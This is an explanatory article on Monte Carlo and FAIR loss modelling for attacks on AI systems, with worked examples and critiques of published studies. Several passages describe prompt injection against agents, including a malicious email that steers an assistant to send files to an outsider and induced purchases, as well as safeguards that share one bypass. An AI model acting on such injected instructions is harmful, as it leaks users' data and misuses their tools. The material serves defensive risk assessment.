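# Monte Carlo simulation for estimating the impact of threats to AI systems

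## What a Monte Carlo threat estimate computes

A Monte Carlo threat estimate forecasts the harm that attacks on an AI system will do over a set period, usually a year. The analyst builds a small model of how many attacks will occur, what share of them will succeed, and how much each success will cost. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so the analyst gives each one a range of possible values, some more likely than others. A computer then simulates the period thousands of times, drawing a new random value for each uncertain number every time. From these simulations, the analyst calculates the average loss and how much the loss varies around it. A company can use the result to judge whether a safeguard is worth its price, or how much of the loss to insure.

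The Monte Carlo method began in 1946, when the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, playing solitaire while recovering from an illness, wanted to know the chance of winning a game of Canfield. After trying for a long time to calculate it with combinatorics, he realized he could play a hundred games and count the wins. He and John von Neumann applied the idea to neutron diffusion at Los Alamos, and a colleague named it after the casino where Ulam's uncle gambled. A threat estimate uses the same method, but simulates a year of attacks instead of a card game.

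### The attacks and their harms

Attackers can break into the servers behind an AI system, as they can with any other software. They can also exploit the way a model learns from data or responds to input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, supplies the standard vocabulary for this second kind of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to make a trained model produce the wrong output. Altered images have caused vision models to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes some of the training examples, so the model is faulty before anyone uses it. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to work out its architecture or parameters, which the owner may have spent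 a great deal to develop.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker writes instructions into text that a language model will read, such as a customer's message or a web page, and the model follows them. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* attributes this weakness to the way AI systems take in conversation and instructions as a single stream, whereas conventional software treats untrusted input as data. Hostile text can therefore pass for a command. If the model can also look up records or call other programs, the attacker may get it to leak data or misuse those tools.

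*Who Pays the Price?* (2026) describes tests of prompt injection against web agents, which are models that browse and act on websites for a user. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of attempts across four configurations. One of the harms was a purchase induced by the attack. Attacks aimed at users seldom disrupted the task the user had requested, so the user could get the right result and still be harmed.

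### Frequency and magnitude

To combine threats as different as a misread stop sign and an induced purchase in one estimate, analysts borrow Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a cyber risk framework developed by Jack Jones. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) ranks FAIR among the most established quantitative frameworks in the field. It also notes that well-known alternatives, such as the standard ISO/IEC 27005, do not prescribe a single way to estimate how often losses occur or how large they are. FAIR divides the problem into those two parts. The Open Group, an industry consortium, maintains a version of it called the *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, which defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss".

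FAIR further divides frequency by separating threat events, in which somebody acts against the system, from loss events, in which the action succeeds. A hacker's failed attack on a web server is a threat event but not a loss event. The attack frequency is the rate of threat events, and the attack success rate, which FAIR calls "vulnerability", is the share of them that become loss events. Multiplying the two gives the loss event frequency. The other side of the scheme is the loss magnitude, or severity, which is the cost of one successful attack. It includes the direct loss and any further losses that follow when customers, regulators or courts react.

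An analyst can break attack frequency and the probability of success into lower-level factors. Attack frequency depends on how often an attacker comes into contact with the system and how likely the attacker is then to act. Success depends on whether the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences, both of which FAIR expresses as percentiles of the population of attackers. The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA)* has the analyst repeatedly draw a random value for each and count how often the attacker's capability is higher. The same standard advises against using these lower-level factors without a reason, since they are more abstract and often no easier to estimate. That advice suits AI systems well, because testers can attack a chatbot a few hundred times and count the successes, which gives a much firmer estimate than guessing the percentile of the attacker's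 skill.

### The basic algorithm

With attack frequency, success rate and severity in hand, the simulation is short:

1. Draw the number of attacks that attackers attempt in the year.
2. For each attempt, draw whether it succeeds.
3. For each success, draw its severity.
4. Add up the severities. The total is the year's loss, and it is zero if nothing succeeded.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and keep every total.
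6. Summarise the totals.

One pass through the first four steps is a run, and the number of runs is the run count. "Draw" means the computer picks a value at random from a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each value is. For the count in step 1, The Open Group mentions the Poisson distribution, which suits events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Step 2 has two possible outcomes, like the toss of a biased coin. The severity in step 3 can follow any distribution that fits what the analyst knows about costs.

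Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend Monte Carlo simulation for AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, partly because historical data are so scarce, and write that simulation can compensate for the lack. This slightly overstates what simulation can do. It carries the analyst's uncertainty about the inputs through to the result, which a single best guess cannot do, but it adds no data. More runs reduce the simulation error, which is the random variation that comes from a finite number of runs, but not the input error, which comes from wrong numbers or a wrong model.

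### A customer-service assistant

Suppose that a company runs a customer-service assistant built on a language model. Attackers attempt 20 prompt injections a year on average, with the actual count following a Poisson distribution, and 5% of attempts succeed. Each success costs between $10,000 and $300,000, most likely about $50,000. The severity follows a triangular distribution: the probability climbs in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value (the mode) and falls in a straight line to the maximum. All of these are assumed figures, and the 5% is far below the rates in *Who Pays the Price?*

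In one run, the computer might draw 23 attempts, of which two succeed. It then draws severities of $64,000 and $141,000 and records a loss of $205,000 for the year. In the next run, it might draw 17 attempts, none of which succeeds, and record a loss of zero.

The figure that people usually ask for first is the expected loss, the average harm over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here it takes no simulation at all. The mean of a triangular distribution is the sum of its minimum, mode and maximum divided by three:

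($10,000 + $50,000 + $300,000) / 3 = $120,000

The expected annual loss is attack frequency times success rate times mean severity:

20 × 0.05 × $120,000 = $120,000

The two results agree only because the company expects exactly one success a year. With 40 attempts the expected loss would be $240,000, but a success would still cost $120,000 on average. Multiplying the means gives the exact expected loss for distributions of any shape, as long as the size of a loss does not depend on how many losses there are. Simulating 10,000 years just to get this average would give $120,000 plus or minus some simulation error, which is less accurate than multiplying.

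The expected loss is a poor description of any particular year, though. If attempts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 20 and each succeeds independently with probability 0.05, then successes follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The chance of a year with no successes, and therefore no loss, is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The remaining years cost about $190,000 on average, and half of all years cost less than about $83,000. There is about a 14% chance of two years in a row without a loss, after which a manager who set aside the expected $120,000 may well conclude that the estimate was too high.

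### Percentiles and the loss exceedance curve

A manager can learn more about the bad years from a percentile. The 95th percentile of annual loss is the amount that the loss stays at or below in 95 years out of 100. In an example from The Open Group, the loss stays below $1 million nine times out of ten, so the 90th percentile is $1 million.

A loss exceedance curve shows all the percentiles at once. Its horizontal axis is an amount of money and its vertical axis is the probability that the loss is greater than that amount, so the curve falls from left to right. To draw one, the analyst only has to rank the simulated years from largest loss to smallest and divide each rank by the number of years. This method is given in Verisk's *Exceedance probability curve*, a guide from a company that supplies catastrophe models to insurers. In 10,000 simulated years, the largest loss has a probability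 of 0.01% and the second largest 0.02%. The 500th largest has a probability of 5%, so it is the estimate of the 95th percentile.

With a large enough run count, the simulation of the customer-service assistant settles on these values:

| Annual loss greater than | Share of years |
|---|---|
| $0 | 63% |
| $100,000 | 46% |
| $200,000 | 24% |
| $300,000 | 11% |
| $400,000 | 4.5% |
| $500,000 | 1.7% |

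The 95th percentile is about $389,000, more than three times the expected loss, and the 99th is about $550,000. No single injection can cost more than $300,000 in this model, so the last three rows contain only years with at least two successful injections, which the multiplication above does not show.

A cybersecurity model by Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen, which Mullins translated in *Inherent and Residual Risk Simulation*, compares three curves: the risk without safeguards, the risk that remains with them, and the risk the organisation will tolerate. If the remaining risk is above the tolerance curve at a given loss size, the organisation faces losses of that size more often than it has agreed to accept. It may be well within its tolerance for losses of $100,000 but exceed it for losses of $500,000.

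The far right of the curve is the least trustworthy part. The Open Group notes that most losses from information systems are small, with a remote chance of a very large one. When such rare losses make up much of the average, the distribution has a heavy tail. The triangular distribution has no such tail. It stops at $300,000, so no number of runs would produce an injection costing $2 million. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) treats software exploits in general more realistically. It draws the loss per incident from a log-normal distribution, which has no upper limit, fitted to published median and 95th-percentile losses by industry. The paper acknowledges that even this choice understates the extreme tail. If an analyst reports the assistant's 99th percentile as $550,000, that figure is mostly a consequence of the $300,000 maximum entered for a single injection.

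### Where a formula is enough, and where it is not

For a simple model, the formula is a better way to find the average loss than simulation. A formula also gives the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the number of losses follows a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of the total loss is the square root of the product of the expected number of losses and the mean squared severity, or about $136,000 for the assistant. Percentiles have no such short formula, so simulation becomes useful for estimating them.

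It does so only if the analyst draws the number of attacks in each run instead of multiplying by an average. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) reports a FAIR simulation with 10,000 runs, based on the 2023 cyber incident at the casino company MGM Resorts. The mean annual loss was $92.58 million, the standard deviation $16.87 million and the 95th percentile $122.03 million. The 95th percentile is only about 1.3 times the mean, against 3.2 times for the assistant. The mean is also more than five standard deviations above zero, so practically no simulated year can have been free of incidents. The study used the loss event frequency to scale the simulated losses. If it did this by multiplying by an average frequency, the figures describe how much a year with such an attack might cost, not the spread of losses over ordinary years. The same shortcut applied to the assistant would draw one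 severity per run and multiply it by one success a year. The mean would still be $120,000, but every year would have a loss, none would cost more than $300,000, and the standard deviation would drop from $136,000 to $64,000.

The simple formula can get even the average wrong when a limit applies to losses. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay whatever part of the company's annual loss exceeds $300,000. Applying the contract to the expected loss of $120,000 gives a payout of zero. Applying it to each simulated year gives an average payout of about $12,000 a year, because the loss exceeds the threshold in 11% of years. The formula also has trouble with losses that depend on timing. If an attack does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed, and stops doing harm once staff shut it down, the loss depends on which of several uncertain events comes first. Simulating that sequence is usually much easier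 than solving for the loss mathematically.

Microsoft has a broader objection to multiplying likelihood by impact: the product makes severe but unlikely failures look small, so teams dismiss them. It argues that a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global deployment, though that would take billions of interactions a day, which few systems have. Counting attacks per year, as step 1 of the algorithm requires, instead of using a probability per interaction solves part of this problem. But rare, severe losses still look small in the expected annual loss. A one-in-a-thousand-year loss of $50 million adds only $50,000 to it, about as much as a nuisance that costs $1,000 every week. An exceedance curve clearly distinguishes the two, provided that the analyst included the rare event in the model.

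Dependence between attacks is the hardest of these complications and the easiest to leave out. The Open Group assumes in its method that the risk factors are independent and identically distributed. Touzet and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for AI, which is that attackers learn. Someone whose first hundred phishing messages fail to get past a detector uses those failures to write the next one, so a model that treats every attempt as independent, with the same chance of success, will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

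Dependence between attempts can matter a great deal even when the average success rate is right. Suppose a second company faces the same 20 attempts a year with the same severities. Its assistant resists every injection in nine years out of ten, on average. In the tenth, an attacker finds a wording that works half the time, and others copy it. The expected annual loss is 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 × $120,000 = $120,000, the same as for the first company. But the second company loses nothing in most years and about $1.2 million in a typical bad one. Its loss exceeds $1 million in roughly 7% of years, compared with fewer than one year in 10,000 for the first company.

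## Define the attack scenario and build the loss model

The customer-service assistant was easy to simulate because its threat was already defined narrowly, as prompt injections over one year, each with a cost. Most estimates start with a vaguer threat, such as "someone could hack our chatbot", and nobody can estimate how often that would happen. The analyst first has to decide who attacks what, by which route, with what harm and over what period.

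### From a vague threat to a scenario

The *Cyber Risk Scenario Taxonomy* (2025) from the FAIR Institute, the membership body that promotes FAIR, defines a risk scenario as a probable loss event within a set time, with a stated attacker, method, asset and effect. The Institute's *Announcing a FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios* puts these elements into a template: a threat impacts an asset via a method, causing an effect. With the time period added, the sentence for the assistant might read: "In the next twelve months, outsiders posing as customers obtain other customers' order records by writing instructions into chat messages, causing notification costs and refunds."

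The attacker and the route in that sentence determine which logged events count as attempts, and the asset and the effect determine which costs belong in the severity. The analyst needs a separate scenario for an employee who copies the same records, because employees act at a different rate and succeed more often. If two scenarios can lead to the same refunds, the analyst has to assign the refunds to one of them, or the total will include them twice.

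For generative AI, the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* sets out a five-step procedure called FAIR-AIR:

1. Recognise where the risk comes from. The playbook lists five sources: staff using AI tools without approval, building a foundation model, hosting on a language model, using a managed one, and active cyber attack.
2. Write scenarios for each source that applies.
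3. Quantify them with FAIR.
4. Find what drives the largest ones, such as the rate at which staff with access to sensitive data click on phishing links.
5. Compare the possible treatments and decide.

The playbook's sample result is a 5% probability that employees will leak sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million. An analyst could simulate this almost as written. A 5% chance of at least one leak corresponds to a Poisson frequency of 0.051 leaks a year, and the expected loss is about $250,000. But it is unclear whether $5 million is an average or a bad case, so the analyst still needs a range for the severity.

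A later article, the FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents*, applies FAIR-AIR to AI agents, but its main example contains an arithmetic error. An agent checks 500 vendors a day and emails them about security problems. The article assumes that 0.5% of checks produce a damaging email and arrives at 2.5 a week, but 0.5% of 500 is 2.5 a day, or about 900 a year. At the article's cost of $50,000 to $250,000 per incident, the loss would be at least $45 million a year, not the stated $6 million to $12 million. The model also needs an attack success rate, or its equivalent for accidents, between the bad email and the loss, because not every malformed email would lead to a settlement.

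The same article takes a useful screening rule from Meta. An agent should combine no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The article puts the success rate of targeted prompt injection near 100% for an agent with all three properties and no human check. That is well above the rates in *Who Pays the Price?* and too high to use as a default. The rule is more useful for deciding which scenarios to write first than for supplying their numbers.

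von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, partly automated this narrowing with a tool called ThreatFinderAI. The user draws the system's architecture, and the tool looks up known threats to each component. They tried it with a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters from its customer database. The firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main concern, which reduced ten assets to four. For the customer data, the tool suggested six threats, of which three remained after the team excluded attacks on model training. The team then set aside theft from the database itself, since the firm already faced that risk without the language model. This left leaks through the prompt and sensitive material in the output. Leaving out the existing risk was right for a decision about adopting the model, but it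 would be wrong in an estimate of the firm's total exposure.

### Attacks per year times severity

The simplest loss model adds up a random number of random losses:

annual loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

N is the number of successful attacks in the year, and each X is the severity of one attack. The assistant example used this structure, with a Poisson count and a triangular severity. ThreatFinderAI uses a log-normal severity. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, or bell curve.

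The analyst can fit a log-normal distribution to two numbers. Say that experts are 90% sure that one successful injection will cost between $20,000 and $500,000. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, the fit is:

median = √($20,000 × $500,000) = $100,000

σ = ln($500,000 / $20,000) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.98

mean = $100,000 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ $161,000

σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm and controls how far the tail extends. With one success a year, the assistant's expected annual loss rises from $120,000 to $161,000. A single injection now has about one chance in a thousand of costing more than $2 million, a loss that was impossible under the triangular distribution.

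The mean depends heavily on whether the experts are overconfident. If their 90% range actually contains the cost only 60% of the time, σ is 1.91 instead of 0.98. The median stays at $100,000, but the mean rises to about $622,000. Overconfidence can therefore distort the estimate more than simulation error does, so the result depends heavily on how the analyst questions the experts.

ThreatFinderAI labels the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the simulated loss "optimistic", "expected" and "pessimistic". The middle label is wrong because the 50th percentile is the median, which is lower than the mean when losses are skewed. With the log-normal severity above, the assistant's median annual loss is less than $70,000, while its expected loss is $161,000. For rare attacks, the median can be zero, because more than half of the runs contain no loss when the expected number of losses in the period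 is below about 0.69. An attack that succeeds once in ten years at an average cost of $161,000 has an expected loss of about $16,000 a year, but the tool would report an "expected" loss of zero.

The law firm's published results also don't match their inputs. The inputs were zero to two data protection fines in ten years, each costing between 10,000 and 100,000 Swiss francs, with 90% confidence. A log-normal fitted to that range has a mean of about 40,000 francs, so even two fines would cost about 81,000 on average, but the published "expected" figure is 139,647. For lost customers, the top of the frequency range is five losses, which would cost about 1.26 million francs on average, but the published figure is 1.82 million. Multiplying the top of the frequency range by the mean severity is a quick check that would have exposed the discrepancy. Von der Assen and colleagues also call these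 losses annualised, although the inputs cover a decade. The case still illustrates the procedure well, but its amounts are too unreliable to use.

An expert's range for the number of attacks in a year can be too wide for a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter, the mean, also fixes its width. With a mean of 12 attacks a year, about 90% of years have between 7 and 18. An expert who answers "between 3 and 30" is giving a much wider range, usually because they don't know the average rate. The remedy is to draw the average rate at random in each run, from a distribution that covers the expert's uncertainty, and then draw the year's count from a Poisson distribution with that rate.

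*Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks* (Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar simulation to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, using attack likelihoods and impact ranges as inputs. Its main case, a ransomware attack on a machine learning system, has an expected loss of about $1.6 million a year and a heavy-tailed loss distribution. That average could mean a loss of $1.6 million every year or one of $32 million every twenty years, so an estimate should state frequency and severity as well as the expected annual loss.

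The model's structure treats a successful attack as a single event and does not represent the steps that lead to it. Better inputs do not fix this weakness. Filtering incoming messages and restricting the assistant's access to records both act on the same success rate, so an analyst cannot use the model to decide between them.

### Attacks in several steps

Most attacks on AI agents have to get past several obstacles. Schneider (2026), in *Verifying agentic AI controls with attack tree micro simulations*, describes an attack on an office assistant that reads email. A malicious email has to survive content scanning, enter the model's context, turn the model away from its assigned task, get it to open files, and finally get it to send them to an outsider. There is a safeguard at each of the five steps. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is

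P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance of passing that step for an attack that has already passed the earlier ones. If each chance is one half, about 3% of attacks succeed.

Where attackers have alternatives, the formula changes. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, draw attack trees for a healthcare assistant. Some branches require every condition below them, sometimes in a fixed order, while others require only one. To leak patient records in one of their examples, an attacker must first control what reaches the model, either as a malicious user or by intercepting the traffic, and then carry out a prompt injection. If being a malicious user works 20% of the time, interception 5% and the injection 10%, and the outcomes are independent, the attack succeeds in

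(1 − 0.80 × 0.95) × 0.10 = 2.4%

of cases. These percentages are invented for illustration. Nagaraja and Bahsi score the steps with a standard measure of how exploitable a software vulnerability is, and converting such scores to probabilities is a separate problem. Their trees are most useful for finding the points that many attack paths share, where one safeguard can block several of them.

A tree gives the chance of reaching one goal. To estimate losses when an attack may stop halfway, or damage several components, the analyst can simulate its movement through a graph of the system. Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, do this for a company that rents out automated vehicles. Each vehicle has a perception system and a location system, which attackers can reach from outside, and a decision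 system, which they can reach only through one of the other two. A simulated attack proceeds as follows:

1. Draw where the attack enters: perception, location or both.
2. For each system it tries to enter, draw whether the defence fails. If every defence holds, the attack ends without a loss.
3. From each compromised system, draw whether the attack spreads to the systems connected to it.
4. Draw the losses for the systems affected and combine them.

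Different types of loss combine differently. Camacho and colleagues add up the costs of damaged equipment, but for downtime they count only the longest outage, at €100 an hour, because a vehicle's outages overlap. If the graph has loops, an attack can return to a system it failed to compromise. To handle this, the simulation repeats step 3 a random number of times, which represents the number of moves the attacker makes before being detected or finishing.

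The published inputs are detailed enough to work through one type of attack by hand. The location system is the more likely entry point for a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its users. With no added safeguards, each defence fails about 90% of the time. Multiplying the average probabilities along each route gives a 90% chance that the attack gets in and an 81% chance that it reaches the decision system. A firewall reduces these chances to 6.7% and 0.24%.

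This method can need many inputs because an attack may enter at any combination of points. Ten possible entry points require 1,023 probabilities. Camacho and colleagues suggest simplifying this by assuming that some share of attacks hit every entry point at once and the rest are divided equally among single entry points. A more serious weakness is that the simulation follows only the links the analyst drew. If a maintenance port also leads to the decision system but the analyst left it out of the graph, its contribution to the loss is zero in every run.

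### Safeguards that fail together

The firewall's 0.24% may be too low because the model samples its failures at the entrance and at the inner boundary independently. If the method that gets through at the entrance also works at the inner boundary, the attack reaches the decision system in up to 6.7% of cases, about 28 times as often.

The same error can arise with safeguards that look quite different from one another. Suppose that an assistant has a filter on incoming text, a second model that checks for departures from the task, and a filter on outgoing text, and that each fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail in

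0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.1%

of attacks. But suppose that one attack in twenty uses a technique that defeats all three, for instance an encoding that none of them can read. For each safeguard to have the same 10% failure rate overall, it must fail against about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%

which is fifty times higher. With 20 attempts a year and an average severity of $161,000, the expected annual loss is about $3,200 if the failures are independent and about $162,000 if they are not.

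Testing the safeguards one at a time cannot distinguish these two cases, because each safeguard fails 10% of the time in both. Testers have to run the same attacks against all three and count how often they fail together. In 200 attacks, they should see about ten joint failures in the dependent case and most likely none in the independent one. Schneider makes the same objection to multiplying bypass rates and recommends testing the complete path for the most damaging attacks. When no such test is possible, the analyst should show the loss at a joint failure rate of 10% as well as at 0.1%, because three safeguards that each fail in 10% of attacks cannot all fail in more than 10%.

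The simulation models dependence between safeguard failures with one extra draw per attack. It first draws the attack's type, ordinary or universal, and then draws whether each safeguard fails, using the probability for that type. A more detailed version draws the attacker's skill on a continuous scale and makes every safeguard more likely to fail as skill rises.

An attacker's skill can also affect both the success rate and the severity. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticises a formula then used to protect US infrastructure against terrorism, partly because it ignores correlations among its three terms. Suppose 95% of attackers are amateurs who succeed 1% of the time and do $10,000 of harm when they succeed, while 5% are professionals who succeed half the time and do $400,000 of harm. The average success rate is 3.45% and the average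 harm an attacker could do is $29,500, which gives an expected loss of about $1,000 per attempt. Calculating each group's contribution separately gives about $10,100. Multiplying the averages underestimates the loss because professionals, though only 5% of attackers, carry out most of the successful attacks. Splitting the scenario in two, or averaging severity only over successful attacks, removes the error.

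### Attackers who choose

In all the models so far, attacks arrive at a rate that doesn't depend on what the defender does. That may be roughly true of automated attacks on every chatbot on the internet, but it isn't true of an attacker who picks targets. Cox's more fundamental objection is that an adversary's choice depends on what he wants and knows, so a fixed probability for it can be misleading even if well-calibrated experts supply it.

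In one example from *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a defender ranks five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker knows the ranking. The attacker expects strong defences against the top two and expects the bottom two to fail, so he chooses the third. Because he knows the ranking, the two attacks that the defender considered most likely now have a probability of zero.

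Secrecy does not solve the problem. In another of their examples, an attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing them to 200,000. Since B is the better bet for the attacker, a conventional analysis gives it a probability of 100% and puts all the protection there. But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether a plan will work. If he learns that B will fail, he switches to A. The expected deaths, worked out from Brown and Cox's figures, are:

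| What the attacker can find out in advance | Protect heavily against B | Protect lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether either plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that he prefers A if both would work. The conventional analysis is right in the first row, as Brown and Cox acknowledge, but badly wrong in the last. They recommend choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad, which here means protecting lightly against both. An attacker is well placed to do this kind of research if he can query a public chatbot as often as he likes before making a serious attempt.

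Adversarial risk analysis is a more ambitious response. It simulates the attacker's decision and uses the result as the attack probability. Game theory also models the choices of both sides, but adversarial risk analysis, as *Insider threat modeling* (2019) explains, solves the problem only for the defender, using what she knows and how unsure she is about the rest. In the version that *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) applies to computer systems, the defender installs her safeguards, and the attacker observes them and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

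expected utility = p × (utility of success) + (1 − p) × (utility of failure)

Utility measures how much the attacker values an outcome, and p is his estimate of the chance of success. The defender knows neither, so she gives each a probability distribution. The computer draws a value from each distribution, works out the best action for an attacker with those values, and repeats this thousands of times. If attacking her system is the best action in 30% of the draws, the model assigns 30% of this attacker's attempts to her system. She then runs the loss simulation with that figure, and repeats both stages for every set of safeguards she is considering. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) warns that combining simulation and optimisation can require a lot of computation.

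Camacho and colleagues apply this to the rented vehicles. A criminal gang makes an average of three attempts a year and a cyberterrorist group makes four, and both can choose between the company and two competitors. The gang sells stolen records for about €100 each. With no added safeguards, it believes that an attack on one of the company's outer systems has a 65% chance of success and that a successful attack would yield 330 records on average, so it expects to make about €21,000. A module that protects the vehicle's machine learning from manipulated inputs lowers the chance of success to 15% and the yield to 180 records, which reduces the expected takings to €2,700. The gang can expect about €15,000 from a competitor's vehicle. The module therefore protects the company both by stopping attacks and by diverting the gang to competitors, and a model with a fixed attack frequency would include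 only the first benefit.

The second benefit may not last. In this case the attackers always attack somebody, so the module only moves attacks to the competitors. The model holds the competitors' defences constant, but if the competitors install the same module, the gang has no reason to prefer them and some of the attacks come back.

The cyberterrorists' choice is less well founded. Camacho and colleagues value the group's notoriety at €6 million for each death and use an exponential utility that strongly draws the group to large outcomes. If notoriety enters that function in euros, like the other amounts, one additional death multiplies the group's utility by at least 400, while a drop in the chance of success from 75% to 15% only divides it by five. The group then chooses almost entirely by expected death toll and hardly considers whether the attack will work. Without safeguards, it expects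 an attack on the vehicle's machine learning to kill 25 people. Yet the model leaves these deaths out of the company's losses, which include only financial costs, equipment and downtime. The average financial cost of such an attack is €24,000.

Across all types of attack, the simulated 95th percentile of annual loss is €1.32 million before any new safeguards. It falls to about €60,000 with the best set the company can afford, which combines the module, patch management with intrusion detection, and basic insurance. Little of that reduction depends on the attackers' choices. Most of the initial loss comes from ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which the model assumes occur 32 times a year and cost an average of €21,000 per success, for a total of about €600,000 a year. The figure of 32 is based on the number of US transport organisations that reported such attacks in 2022, so it counts victims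 across an industry, but the model requires the rate of attacks on one vehicle.

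## Find values for attack frequency, success rate and loss

Nobody can tell from a simulation's results that an input, such as the vehicle model's 32 attacks a year, doesn't fit the system being simulated. The analyst should therefore record every input's value and range, exactly what was counted, on which system, and when, and label the input as measured or assumed. Measured inputs come from tests, logs or incident records of the system itself or similar ones. Assumed inputs are numbers that the analyst or an expert chose without such data.

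For AI systems, the success rate is usually the easiest input to measure, because the owner can arrange test attacks at any time. Attack frequency is much harder to find because it depends on what outsiders do. Loss figures are plentiful, but few describe the loss in the analyst's scenario.

### Success rates from red-team tests

A red team attacks a system at its owner's request to find weaknesses. If a red team tries 200 different injections against the customer-service assistant and 10 succeed, the success rate is 5%. If none succeed, using a success rate of zero would make every simulated year free of losses, although the testers have learned only that 200 attempts were too few to find a success.

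Laplace's rule, which takes its name from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the results:

estimated success rate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of successes and n is the number of tests. Ten successes in 200 tests give 11/202, or 5.4%. Zero successes in 200 tests give 1/202, or 0.5%.

The rule follows from treating every success rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely before the tests. If the true rate is p, the chance of the observed sequence of s successes and n − s failures is pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Weighting each value of p by this chance gives a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1, whose mean is Laplace's estimate. After 10 successes in 200 tests, the distribution gives a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 3.1% and 8.3%.

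The simulation should draw one rate from this distribution at the start of each run and apply it to all of that year's attempts. If it drew a new rate for every attempt, the high and low draws would cancel out, and the results would be the same as with a fixed rate of 5.4%.

When no attacks succeed, the estimated success rate depends heavily on the starting assumption. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a success and half a failure. This barely changes the estimate for ten successes (5.2%) but halves the estimate for zero successes, to 0.25%. A rate based on zero successes is therefore partly an assumption and should be recorded as one.

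The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that injections against a browser agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Laplace's rule gives an estimated success rate of 0.76%. With 20 attempts a year and an average severity of $161,000, the expected annual loss is about $25,000, whereas the reported 0% would make it zero. The 0.76% is a rate per scenario, so if the testers made several attempts in each scenario, the rate per attempt is lower.

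Some attacks are too expensive or too slow to test, such as poisoning the training data of a large model. For these, the analyst can use a success rate from published research. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates this with a dataset of published attacks and their success rates under various conditions. It finds the records that best match the system and the attack, and uses them to estimate the success rate. A rate from published research is probably too high, since researchers seldom publish attacks that fail. It still counts as a measured input, but the analyst should note which system the researchers tested.

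### Repeated tests of the same attack

Laplace's rule treats 200 tests as 200 separate pieces of evidence. But testers often run the same attack several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Suppose the 200 tests were 40 attacks run five times each, and two attacks worked every time while the other 38 never did. The success rate is still 5%, but only 40 attacks provide evidence about what a new attack would do. Laplace's rule applied to those 40 attacks gives 3/42, or 7.1%, with a 90% range of about 2% to 15%.

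The bootstrap gives an interval for the success rate without assuming a particular distribution. The computer draws a new set of results at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the success rate. It does this thousands of times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated rates. The analyst has to decide what to draw, and that choice can affect the interval more than anything else in the calculation.

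*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) uses a bootstrap to compare 34 language models. The researchers recruited 947 people to attack ten simulated AI agents in an online game. Of the 194,331 distinct attacks, 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. The researchers then ran the 210 strongest attacks five times each against every model at three levels of defence, and scored the outputs from 0 to 1. Their bootstrap redraws the five repeats of each attack but keeps the attacks fixed. Each model has 3,150 scores, so the interval around its overall average extends at most about two percentage points either way.

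In the example with 40 attacks, this kind of bootstrap would give an interval from 5% to 5%, because the five repeats of each attack all have the same result. Redrawing the attacks instead gives an interval from 0% to 12.5%. The narrow interval is fine for comparing models on a fixed set of attacks, as Bazinska and colleagues wanted to do, but it is wrong for a threat estimate because the next attacker will probably use a different attack. In their data, the choice of attacks makes a much larger difference than the repeats. The 210 strongest attacks had an average score of 0.56, while the weaker attacks they released publicly averaged 0.18.

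### Single attempts and persistent attackers

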